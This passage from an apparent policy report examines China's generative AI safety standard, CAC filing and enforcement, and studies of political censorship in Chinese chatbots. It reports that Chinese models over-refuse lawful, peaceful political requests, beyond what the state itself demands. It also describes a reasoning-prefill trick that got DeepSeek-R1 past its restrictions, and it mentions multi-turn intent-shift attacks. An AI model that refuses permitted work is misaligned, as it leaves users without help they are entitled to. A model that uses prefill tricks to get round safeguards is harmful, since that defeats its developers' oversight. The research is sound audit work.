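If the software check used another 1,000 fresh outputs, the chance of missing the hazard in both checks would fall to about 14 percent. A lab would need roughly 3,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. Even then, the model would not fail, because one bad answer in 1,000 leaves a score of 99.9 percent.

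This tolerance is reasonable for most of the listed risks. An insulting remark about someone's home region does limited harm, and the provider can delete it, apologise and retrain the model, so the relevant measure is how often such remarks occur. But a single complete answer on how to make a biological weapon could enable an attack if it reached the wrong person, so an average score is a poor measure of that danger.

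The standard also sets no separate pass mark for each risk. In a general question bank of the minimum size, a risk with 20 questions would contribute about 10 to a sample of 1,000, and a model could get all 10 wrong and still score 99 percent. Political risks need only 50 questions each, so each would contribute about 25. A model could fail every question on four of them and still score 90 percent if it answered everything else correctly. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. It allows 15 wrong answers out of 300, and a risk with the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500 would contribute about 12.

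All of these figures apply only if the question bank includes relevant questions, so the 37 percent is optimistic in that sense. If the bank contains nothing about pathogens, the sampled answers probably won't either, whatever the model is able to produce.

Bit Wise points out that the question banks don't require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving, so a model could pass the test and still misbehave when a user words a request cleverly. The 2025 text moves slightly toward red teaming. It suggests a bank of questions that can make the model produce risky output, but only as an example of a measure a lab may take during training.

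### The sentence that disappeared

TC260 once mentioned the hazards that the list leaves out. The standard began as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published that October. The committee issued the final version in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and then turned it into a national standard. All the versions list 31 risks in the same five groups, with only small changes in wording, and set the same main pass marks for data, answers and refusals, but they differ in other ways.

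| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks | None | Deception, self-replication, self-modification; misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons | None |
| Status of the list of 31 risks | Normative | Normative | For reference |
| Building on another company's foundation model | Only if filed | Only if filed | No such clause |
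| After an important update | New assessment and new filing | New in-house assessment | New in-house assessment |
| Updating keywords and questions | No interval | Weekly for keywords, monthly for questions | Weekly for keywords, monthly for questions |
| In-house assessment report | Signatures of the legal representative and the heads of safety and legal assessment | Same | No such clause |
| Supply of chips and software | No such clause | Assess its security and continuity | No such clause |
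| Backdoors in the model | No such clause | No such clause | Regular inspection |

The sentence on long-term risks appears only in TC260-003. It required providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Providers also had to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence covered all the main catastrophic risks, though it addressed loss of control only indirectly.

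The sentence lasted eleven weeks. It was missing from the draft national standard that TC260 published on 17 May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and the final version did not restore it. AI Safety in China likewise found that the finished national standards kept the drafts' focus on current harms over emerging frontier risks.

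Deleting the sentence removed an official acknowledgement of the danger but no testing requirement. The sentence was in chapter 4 of TC260-003, under general provisions, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. A lab could therefore complete every item in its assessment without mentioning weapons or self-replication. The standard set no test questions or passing score for these risks, and specified no result that should delay a launch.

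The drafters gave no reason for the cut in the new text. Perhaps they thought a national standard should contain only duties an assessor can check, and "pay close attention" is not one. TC260 was still interested in such risks and took them up four months later in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. This moved the subject out of a document that labs use to get approval and into one they can ignore.

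### Could the same tests cover weapons and cyberattacks?

The details of China's censorship tests make the argument that Beijing could adapt them to cover catastrophic risk look stronger. It could add questions about weapons or hacking to the same question banks and use the same pass marks and retests.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding tests for catastrophic risk to the pre-launch assessment. It suggests that labs might have to run the frontier risk evaluations developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and report the results. Each lab would also keep a frontier safety policy that commits it in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The paper cites the sentence in the 2024 text as a precedent.

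The change to the standard's text would be modest. TC260 could add a sixth group to the list, with entries for biological weapons, chemical weapons and malware, and require 50 questions on each. Instead of keeping the 90 percent mark, it could allow no answers that would help someone make a nerve agent, just as the standard already allows no failures when assessors check consent for personal information. The standard's data rules would also be useful, because a regulator that can make a lab screen its training data for subversion could make it screen for methods of enhancing a virus.

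Measuring dangerous capability is harder. A refusal test shows whether a model will help, but the danger also depends on how much help it could give. A model that offers a worthless recipe would fail such a test, while a very capable one would pass by refusing, even if a trick question or a change to its weights could later get the answer out of it.

Zhang and colleagues mention question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multi-step tasks, and studies of how much a model improves people's performance. Only the knowledge questions fit easily into the present format. The other two kinds need specialists, secure facilities and sometimes human volunteers, and an official can't check the results by typing a few prompts into a chatbot. Loss of control is the hardest risk to fit into that format, because one answer is little evidence of what a system would do over hours of work with access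 to other software.

Who conducts the assessment also matters. Zhang and colleagues concede that self-assessment can lead to opacity and underreporting, and that government-led systems can become rigid. A lab that writes its own test questions on bioweapons has an incentive to keep them easy. Even a much better version of the standard would not cover models that the lab uses only internally.

China already has some of the expertise needed to test models for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published security tests of fifteen coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two as high-risk. Zhang and colleagues report that CAICT was concerned partly with how often people without professional training could obtain complete attack code. This is much closer to a dangerous-capability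 test than anything in the standard. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has since extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, and that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety. The standard requires none of these tests, so a poor result would not by itself cause a model to fail the security assessment.

Newer standards are slowly beginning to cover the missing subjects. TC260's emergency response guidelines of September 2025 set out procedures for handling AI incidents but mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. A 2026 report on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, concentrates on data leaks and similar faults. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

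The most relevant of the new texts may be a draft national standard from July 2026 on grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing, it combines the probability of a harm with its severity, sorts applications into five levels and applies the strictest level that fits. A rare but catastrophic harm could therefore count for more than a common nuisance, which the 90 percent rule prevents. But because the draft grades applications, a lab's underlying model might never receive its own grade. TC260 is accepting comments on the draft until 13 September 2027.

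## How filing and enforcement work in practice

Neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard describes how a lab gets permission to open a chatbot to the public. The CAC worked out the procedure as it went along. The most detailed account is Bit Wise's 2024 ChinaTalk article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. It draws on official documents and on interviews, held between April and June of that year, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

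### From a finished model to a public launch

A lab that wants to launch a public chatbot in China normally begins with the algorithm filing introduced in 2022, which Bit Wise's sources considered fairly easy and largely a formality. That filing is usually enough for a news feed, but a public chatbot also needs the generative AI filing. Chinese lawyers call the combination a "dual filing system". A lab may also have to file the same model more than once in the algorithm registry. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses.

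The lab submits its generative AI filing through the CAC's provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. The filing includes a report on the lab's own security assessment, the service agreement, the rules for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the bank of test questions. The lab has already run the national standard's tests on its own model, so officials could simply check the paperwork.

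The lab also has to set up test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had contracted this work out to other agencies, though Bit Wise could not find out which ones. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the lab fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and officials test it again. This can take several rounds. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may repeat the process for a long time.

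The Financial Times described the tests from the companies' side in a July 2024 report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team "came to our office and sat in our conference room" to conduct the audit. The company did not pass the first time and was not sure why, so it asked its peers. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt.

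Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, according to people involved in the process. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and the start-up 01.AI all had to take part, so the review reached frontier labs. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), a Euronews article, repeats these findings from the Financial Times without independently corroborating them.

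When the CAC in Beijing accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it and the CAC adds the service to a national list separate from the algorithm registry. The lab must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the service or on its product page, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The CAC also seems to stay in touch with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

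Bit Wise's sources disagreed about several steps. Some said the company starts the generative AI filing, while others said it waits for the CAC to request one after the algorithm filing. Some said provincial offices test models themselves, while others said they only forward the documents to Beijing. Bit Wise speculates that practice may differ by province. It is also unclear which products count as public. Industry insiders said the term is interpreted broadly and sometimes covers products meant only for businesses, which a plain reading of the Interim Measures would exempt.

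The CAC publishes nothing about the content of the official tests. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security would be the main concern. Neither the lawyers' accounts nor the extracts from the Financial Times mention questions about weapons or hacking. Officials may still ask some, but a lab that wants to pass has much more reason to work on how its model answers questions about Xi Jinping than on how it answers questions about pathogens.

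### How a notice became close to a licence

Algorithm filing was designed as a notice after launch, but the generative AI filing takes place before launch and can hold it up.

In the summer of 2023, regulators first fell back on a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. Lawyers called this temporary arrangement "security assessment 2.0". Once the Interim Measures were final, the CAC ran the new filing alone. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

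Specialists have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, cited lawyers' observations that many AI companies no longer needed a licence and now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration more like licensing, because they didn't accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

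Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better than Zhang's, since an official who only records notices would have no reason to send a model back for bad answers. Zhang's description may still be right for simpler products, especially applications that use someone else's filed model and need only the lighter local registration.

In one respect the arrangement is harder on a lab than a formal licence, because a licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a duty to give reasons. The company in Hangzhou had to guess why its model had failed. Officials' discretion could also be useful against catastrophic risk. If they learned that a chatbot gave good advice on nerve agents, they could hold up its filing without waiting for a new law. However, they can delay only the public service in China, and Bit Wise expected some companies to focus on business customers or launch overseas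 first while they waited.

There is little evidence on how long the wait is. The employee in Hangzhou said the whole process "took months", which agrees with Sheehan's account of early applicants. Both accounts concern the first year or so of the system. Sheehan later said that enforcement had become more streamlined, but this was not based on measured waiting times.

### What the registry counts show

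The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed the generative AI filing. The total reached 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 filed that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were among the 346 services in Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It passed 1,000 in the summer of 2026. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 at the end of October.

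The table also includes registrations, the lighter procedure for applications that call a filed model directly. Each monthly rate is the average since the previous row, except the first, which is the average for all of 2024.

| Date | Services filed | New filings a month | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 15 | 159 | Xinhua, MLex |
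| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 31 | 233 | MLex |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 52 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 48 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

These figures show that filing is not a de facto ban. Even companies without great expertise in AI have completed it. The 93 services added in the second quarter of 2025 included ones from the delivery company Shunfeng and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The CAC also handles far more filings than it used to. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk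 models. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce the cost to companies.

A high number of successful filings is weak evidence of how strict the procedure is, because the CAC publishes only those filings and outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The list also does not distinguish companies that passed at once from those that had to retrain their models repeatedly, and it omits companies that gave up.

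Comparing the count with the number of models in China doesn't solve this. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed the filing. Bit Wise notes that academic institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the rest would have been about 56 percent, and some of the companies that hadn't completed the filing may not have applied. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) counts 10,740 Chinese companies in large models, agents, robotics and related fields, but many of them presumably make robots or business software and have nothing to file.

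The rising number of filings doesn't show how long applicants wait. In a stable queue, the average wait equals the number of pending applications divided by the number completed each month. The CAC completed about 67 a month in the autumn of 2026, so the average wait would be one month if 67 applications were pending and about six months if 400 were, but the number pending is not public. The faster pace could come from easier tests, more staff or more applicants. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a business news report, gives 120 new filings for May and June but, like the official notices, doesn't say when the companies applied.

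The list counts services rather than labs, and only a few of its entries come from frontier labs. The latest batch includes three services that run on phones and one human-like companion. Registrations are growing faster than filings, with 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October. A frontier lab normally has to complete the full filing procedure for its own chatbot, while a developer who builds on the lab's filed model can use the lighter registration procedure. The test of the underlying model therefore has to catch problems for all the applications built on it.

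Only one service changed its filing details in the two months covered by the latest notice, although more than 1,100 were already on the list. Chatbot providers update their models often, so most updates evidently don't change the filing. Some labs may file a new model as a new service, in which case the figure would undercount official reviews of updates. Still, it is consistent with the national standard, which does not require a new filing after an update.

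### Campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC carries out much of its visible enforcement in campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright". Local offices search for violations for a few months, platforms delete content, and the CAC announces totals.

The 2025 campaign against AI misuse began at the end of April and was to last three months. Its first phase targeted illegal AI applications and poor labelling, and its second targeted impersonation, rumours, false information and pornography (China Daily, 2025). In February 2026, regulators took action over unlabelled content. A successor campaign later that year was planned for four months and also covered disinformation and harm to minors. It included checks on large models' filing status, safety review and training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

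| Action | AI products or sites dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| Labelling action, February 2026 | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*, those for the labelling action from TechNode (2026), and those for the 2026 campaign from two official summaries carried by the state news agency Xinhua. They are better evidence of how much enforcement took place than of whether it worked. TechNode (2025) reports that Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents by 12 June 2025. That would be most of the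 national total announced eight days later, so either Shanghai did most of the enforcement or the Shanghai and national offices count differently.

The first phase of the 2026 campaign was the most relevant to the labs' own models. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) lists as targets unfiled models, weak safety review and filtering, missing labels, and data poisoning (planting misleading material for a model to learn from). The CAC's office in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba, organised corrections to models' review systems and training data, and frequent retesting. Regulators can evidently make companies change a model already in use.

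Some of the companies' own measures in the same summary go beyond political content. Zhipu built a system to review conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns, a common way of tricking a chatbot. DeepSeek screens its training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, blocks attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The MiniMax example is the only mention in the campaign reports of a hazard close to a large cyberattack, and it is a company safeguard, not a penalty. The CAC gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

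### Penalties for the frontier labs

Most of the published penalties fell on account holders and small applications, but regulators also found violations by leading labs. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre found that 35 apps, including Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot, had collected personal data illegally (OECD, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, 2025). The centre had checked the apps on a single app store over about a month.

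In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three services for breaking the labelling rules: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the virtual-character app Maoxiang (Catbox), and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). MLex identifies ByteDance as the operator of all three. China Daily reports that local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The concern was that unlabelled fakes could mislead the public and help fraudsters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

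None of these reports mentions a fine for ByteDance, which could easily have paid one. Penalties for named employees may deter a large company more than a fine would, since managers care about their own records. But the violation concerned labels, and ByteDance could correct it without changing what its models can do.

Smaller developers can face much harsher enforcement. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that regulators may take down unfiled public services, particularly those with many users or illegal output. It cites the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, who faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. The case suggests that developers can be criminally liable for what their models produce, not only for what they publish themselves. A lab whose model helped someone make a weapon might therefore worry about prosecution, though a court would have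 to apply quite different offences.

### App stores as gatekeepers

App stores do some of the CAC's checking. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special review of AI filings and labels to its store. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that the stores of Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, the other large Chinese phone makers, also set strict conditions for developers and retest apps already on sale.

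In November 2026, Apple also added a compliance page to App Store Connect for developers who offer chatbots, image or video generators, or voice and face editing in mainland China. They can use it to submit their filing details and, where a feature needs one, records of a security assessment. Developers must supply this information when they submit a new app and have until 31 January 2027 to supply it for existing apps, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Those who use another company's technology may also have to show that they have permission.

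App-store checks make it hard for an unfiled chatbot to reach ordinary phone users, even if no official notices it. They do not cover models that people use through a website or download and run themselves. MLex also reports that regulators had a batch of apps removed from stores or shut down for failing to label AI content properly.

### Liability in court

Chinese courts have mostly treated AI as a matter of personal rights. *China TMT* (2025), an update from the law firm Bird & Bird, mentions disputes over cloned voices, face-swapping and virtual humans. It also describes Beijing's first case of faked celebrity images in advertising, which the city's market regulator handled.

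On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, notes that the court based them on existing laws, including the Civil Code. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a provider of generative AI that exists only as software is liable only if it was at fault, so proving that a chatbot caused harm is not enough to establish liability.

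The fault rule is fairly lenient towards labs, because a provider that took reasonable care can defend itself even when its model did damage. How much the rule could reduce catastrophic risk depends on what judges consider reasonable. A court might find a lab negligent for never testing whether its model could help with a cyberattack, or it might accept a completed security assessment as proof of care. Yablonskaya reports that, in the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the higher the duty of care of its developers and providers relative to users. That could matter for AI agents. Civil liability is a weak protection against mass harm in any case, since victims can sue only after the harm and no lab could compensate all of them.

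### Which harms regulators punished

The table sorts the published cases and campaign targets by the harm involved.

| Harm | Examples | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without filing | Unfiled models and unregistered services in both campaigns | Removal |
| Deception | Unlabelled content, invented disasters, fabricated news | Deletion, account penalties, warnings to platforms |
| Impersonation | Cloned voices, swapped faces, fake celebrity images | Account penalties, civil claims |
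| Sexual or violent content | "Undressing" tools, pornographic chatbots, gory videos | Removal, fines, in one case prosecution |
| Harm to minors | Disturbing cartoons, sexual content in AI agents | Account penalties, removal or closure of services |
| Misuse of personal data | 35 apps, including two from frontier labs | Public naming |
| Manipulation of platforms | Automated accounts that imitate real people | Account penalties |
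| Cultural offences | Altered versions of classic novels, low-quality "digital swill" | Account penalties |
| Weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control | None | None |

In the published cases, regulators punished people for what they made with AI, and companies for missing labels or filings, illegal content, or careless handling of data. None of these cases concerned a dangerous capability.

Very few of the cases that the CAC chose to publicise involve open political dissent. Most involve fraud, sexual content, children or personal rights, which many democratic governments also regulate. The filing tests probably remove much of the political content before launch, and the CAC has little reason to publicise what gets through. There is no public breakdown of the millions of deleted items, so political posts may make up a large share of them.

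For the same reason, the absence of dangerous-capability cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The CAC described only a few of the more than 16,000 products and sites in the 2026 campaign. It also reported taking down nine open-source datasets but did not explain what was wrong with them. If officials had quietly made a lab remove hazardous biology data before its model passed the filing, the public record would show only another completed filing.

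## Tests of political censorship in Chinese models

The CAC does not publish its test results, but anyone can ask the finished models political questions and compare their answers with those of foreign models.

### How often the models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose topics that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media or blocked on Wikipedia, or that Human Rights Watch had covered, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, and ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on the 30 least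 sensitive questions.

Three of those Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the much newer Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

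In English, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign country and 28.5 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution about politics can't explain this, because a cautious model would have refused both requests. American models also refused 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so only about 39 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap between China and foreign countries are peculiar to them.

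Cruder comparisons are less reliable. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics was 18 points. With only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts in English, some promoting neutral political facts and others promoting factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table gives the percentage of responses that kept the claim at full strength or strengthened it.

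| Model | Developer | Neutral claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96 | 41 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70 | 83 |

GLM 5.2 behaves like a Western model here, while both DeepSeek models and Kimi clearly do not.

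### Answers that follow the official line

Several studies suggest that Chinese models now give fluent but distorted answers more often. Unlike a refusal, such an answer does not alert users that information is missing. In Pan and Xu's test, about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

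*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested three generations of small Qwen models on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Refusals rose from one to four and then fell to none. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely the remaining answers followed the Party's narrative, and the average rose from 4.3 to 5 over the three generations. The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings.

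Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shift in a much larger test of nine models that interpret images. Across 21,708 trials, the study counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the government's narrative, such as calling detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Refusals fell and official framing rose over four generations of Qwen. Prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model, including the two non-Chinese ones.

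The language of a test affects its results. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank by 42 points, partly because the models deflected more, for instance by redirecting the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of the answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. An audit that uses English prompts and counts only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

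In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 displays with its final answers to see what the answers left out. They asked R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, nearly all in Chinese. R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), its reasoning used key terms from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the wildfires on Maui.

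The 1.9 percent is not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's 36 percent for DeepSeek, because Pan and Xu also counted polite apologies as refusals. The 11 percent is also rough, because a keyword count can count a paraphrase as an omission and fail to flag an answer that names the topic but misrepresents it.

The labs also differ widely. In human reviews of 32 Chinese-language answers per model, Frank found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78 percent of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. GLM-4's answers contained none, and 88 percent of them were accurate. Frank's wider screen of 46 models shows that small samples can mislead, however. Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics more than Western ones by 88 points when tested with eight pairs of questions, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 pairs.

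### Where the censorship sits

A lab can restrict a model by filtering its training data, by fine-tuning it on approved answers and refusals, or by adding a filter to the hosted service. Comparing the official service with a downloaded copy of the model helps distinguish these methods.

| Place | What the lab does | In a downloaded copy? | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes documents or whole sources | Yes | The model lacks the facts, however a user asks |
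| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on approved answers or refusals | Yes | The facts reappear under a different prompt or in another language |
| Hosted service | Runs software that blocks prompts or replaces answers | No | Error messages, or answers that vanish partway through |

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app uses software on the company's servers to monitor both sides of the conversation and interrupt or overwrite R1's answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, attributes the restrictions in Chinese models in general to both training and filters on the hosted service.

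Moonshot's developer interface rejected 55 of Quelle and colleagues' 200 China-critical prompts outright. This filtering doesn't fully explain Kimi K3's low score, because the model complied with only about a third of the 145 prompts that got through.

Downloaded weights do not include the filters on a company's servers, so any censorship in a downloaded copy must come from the model itself. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues selected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three comparison models did not treat as unsafe. R1's 100 percent censorship rate on these prompts is therefore a result of how they were selected. R1 also censored 99.6 percent of the prompts in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi, while DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 percent in English. On a new set of 2,880 questions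 divided evenly among 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions in 86 of the topics.

In nearly all of the 10,030 cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited the official position. Naseh and colleagues got full answers to 98 percent of the prompts by starting R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. R1 could evidently still answer questions on these subjects, so fine-tuning is a better explanation than gaps in its training data. The results for GLM-Z1, another model in Frank's study, also support this explanation, since it answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused to discuss some of the same topics in Chinese.

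Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a different result. They put 100 China-sensitive questions to R1 on DeepSeek's own service and to a copy hosted by Amazon, and only the version on DeepSeek's service stood out from the other models. The trick with the opening words might explain the difference between the two studies. If Amazon's software always made R1 begin by reasoning, the same weights could look much less censored there, though neither study tested this.

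Other researchers have looked for the mechanism of censorship inside the models. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) finds that a signal in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B detects sensitive topics, and that other components amplify this signal into a refusal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions.

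Removing the restriction this way is harder than finding it. When Frank suppressed the political signal in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but began substituting other events, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. In three other models, the share of accurate answers rose only from 47 to 53 percent.

### How far regulation is the cause

Pan and Xu caution that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of regulation, as do Liu and colleagues about theirs. Chinese models also differ from American ones in their training data, their makers' commercial interests and their users.

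Training data contributes to the slant in models' answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues, summarised by Quelle and colleagues, found that models rate governments more favourably in the languages of countries with tighter media control. Western models are also affected, although Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* likewise found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Some of the slant would therefore exist even if China had no rules on AI.

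Training data explains the refusals less well than regulation does. If data were the main cause, each model should behave very differently in Chinese and in English, but Pan and Xu found that the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Regulation also shapes the data, because the national standard requires labs to screen their sources for political content.

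Pan and Xu's most suggestive evidence is that the ChatGLM version they tested, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models. They warn that its academic origins might also explain this, and the newer tests seem to support that caveat. GLM-4 and GLM 5.2 came out long after the Measures and were still unusually frank, so ChatGLM's low refusal rate may have more to do with its developer than with its release date.

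The rules alone don't explain Z.ai's results, since it faces the same ones as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It may have trained its models mainly to handle the Chinese questions that officials ask, or it may rely more on filters in its domestic service. Either way, the rules leave a lab considerable freedom in what it offers to foreigners.

Company caution also influences what the models refuse. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but suppress attempts to organise people. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment partly follow this pattern, refusing 60 percent of requests to mobilise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. But they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising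 anyone, which suggests that the labs restrict more speech than the state does.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such criticism instead of helping with it, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of it as non-mobilising. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests. The models' excessive refusals may be an indirect effect of the rules, because a lab that fears punishment for one forbidden answer has good reason to make its model too cautious. Liu and colleagues also allow that ordinary safety training may have led the models to refuse political requests.

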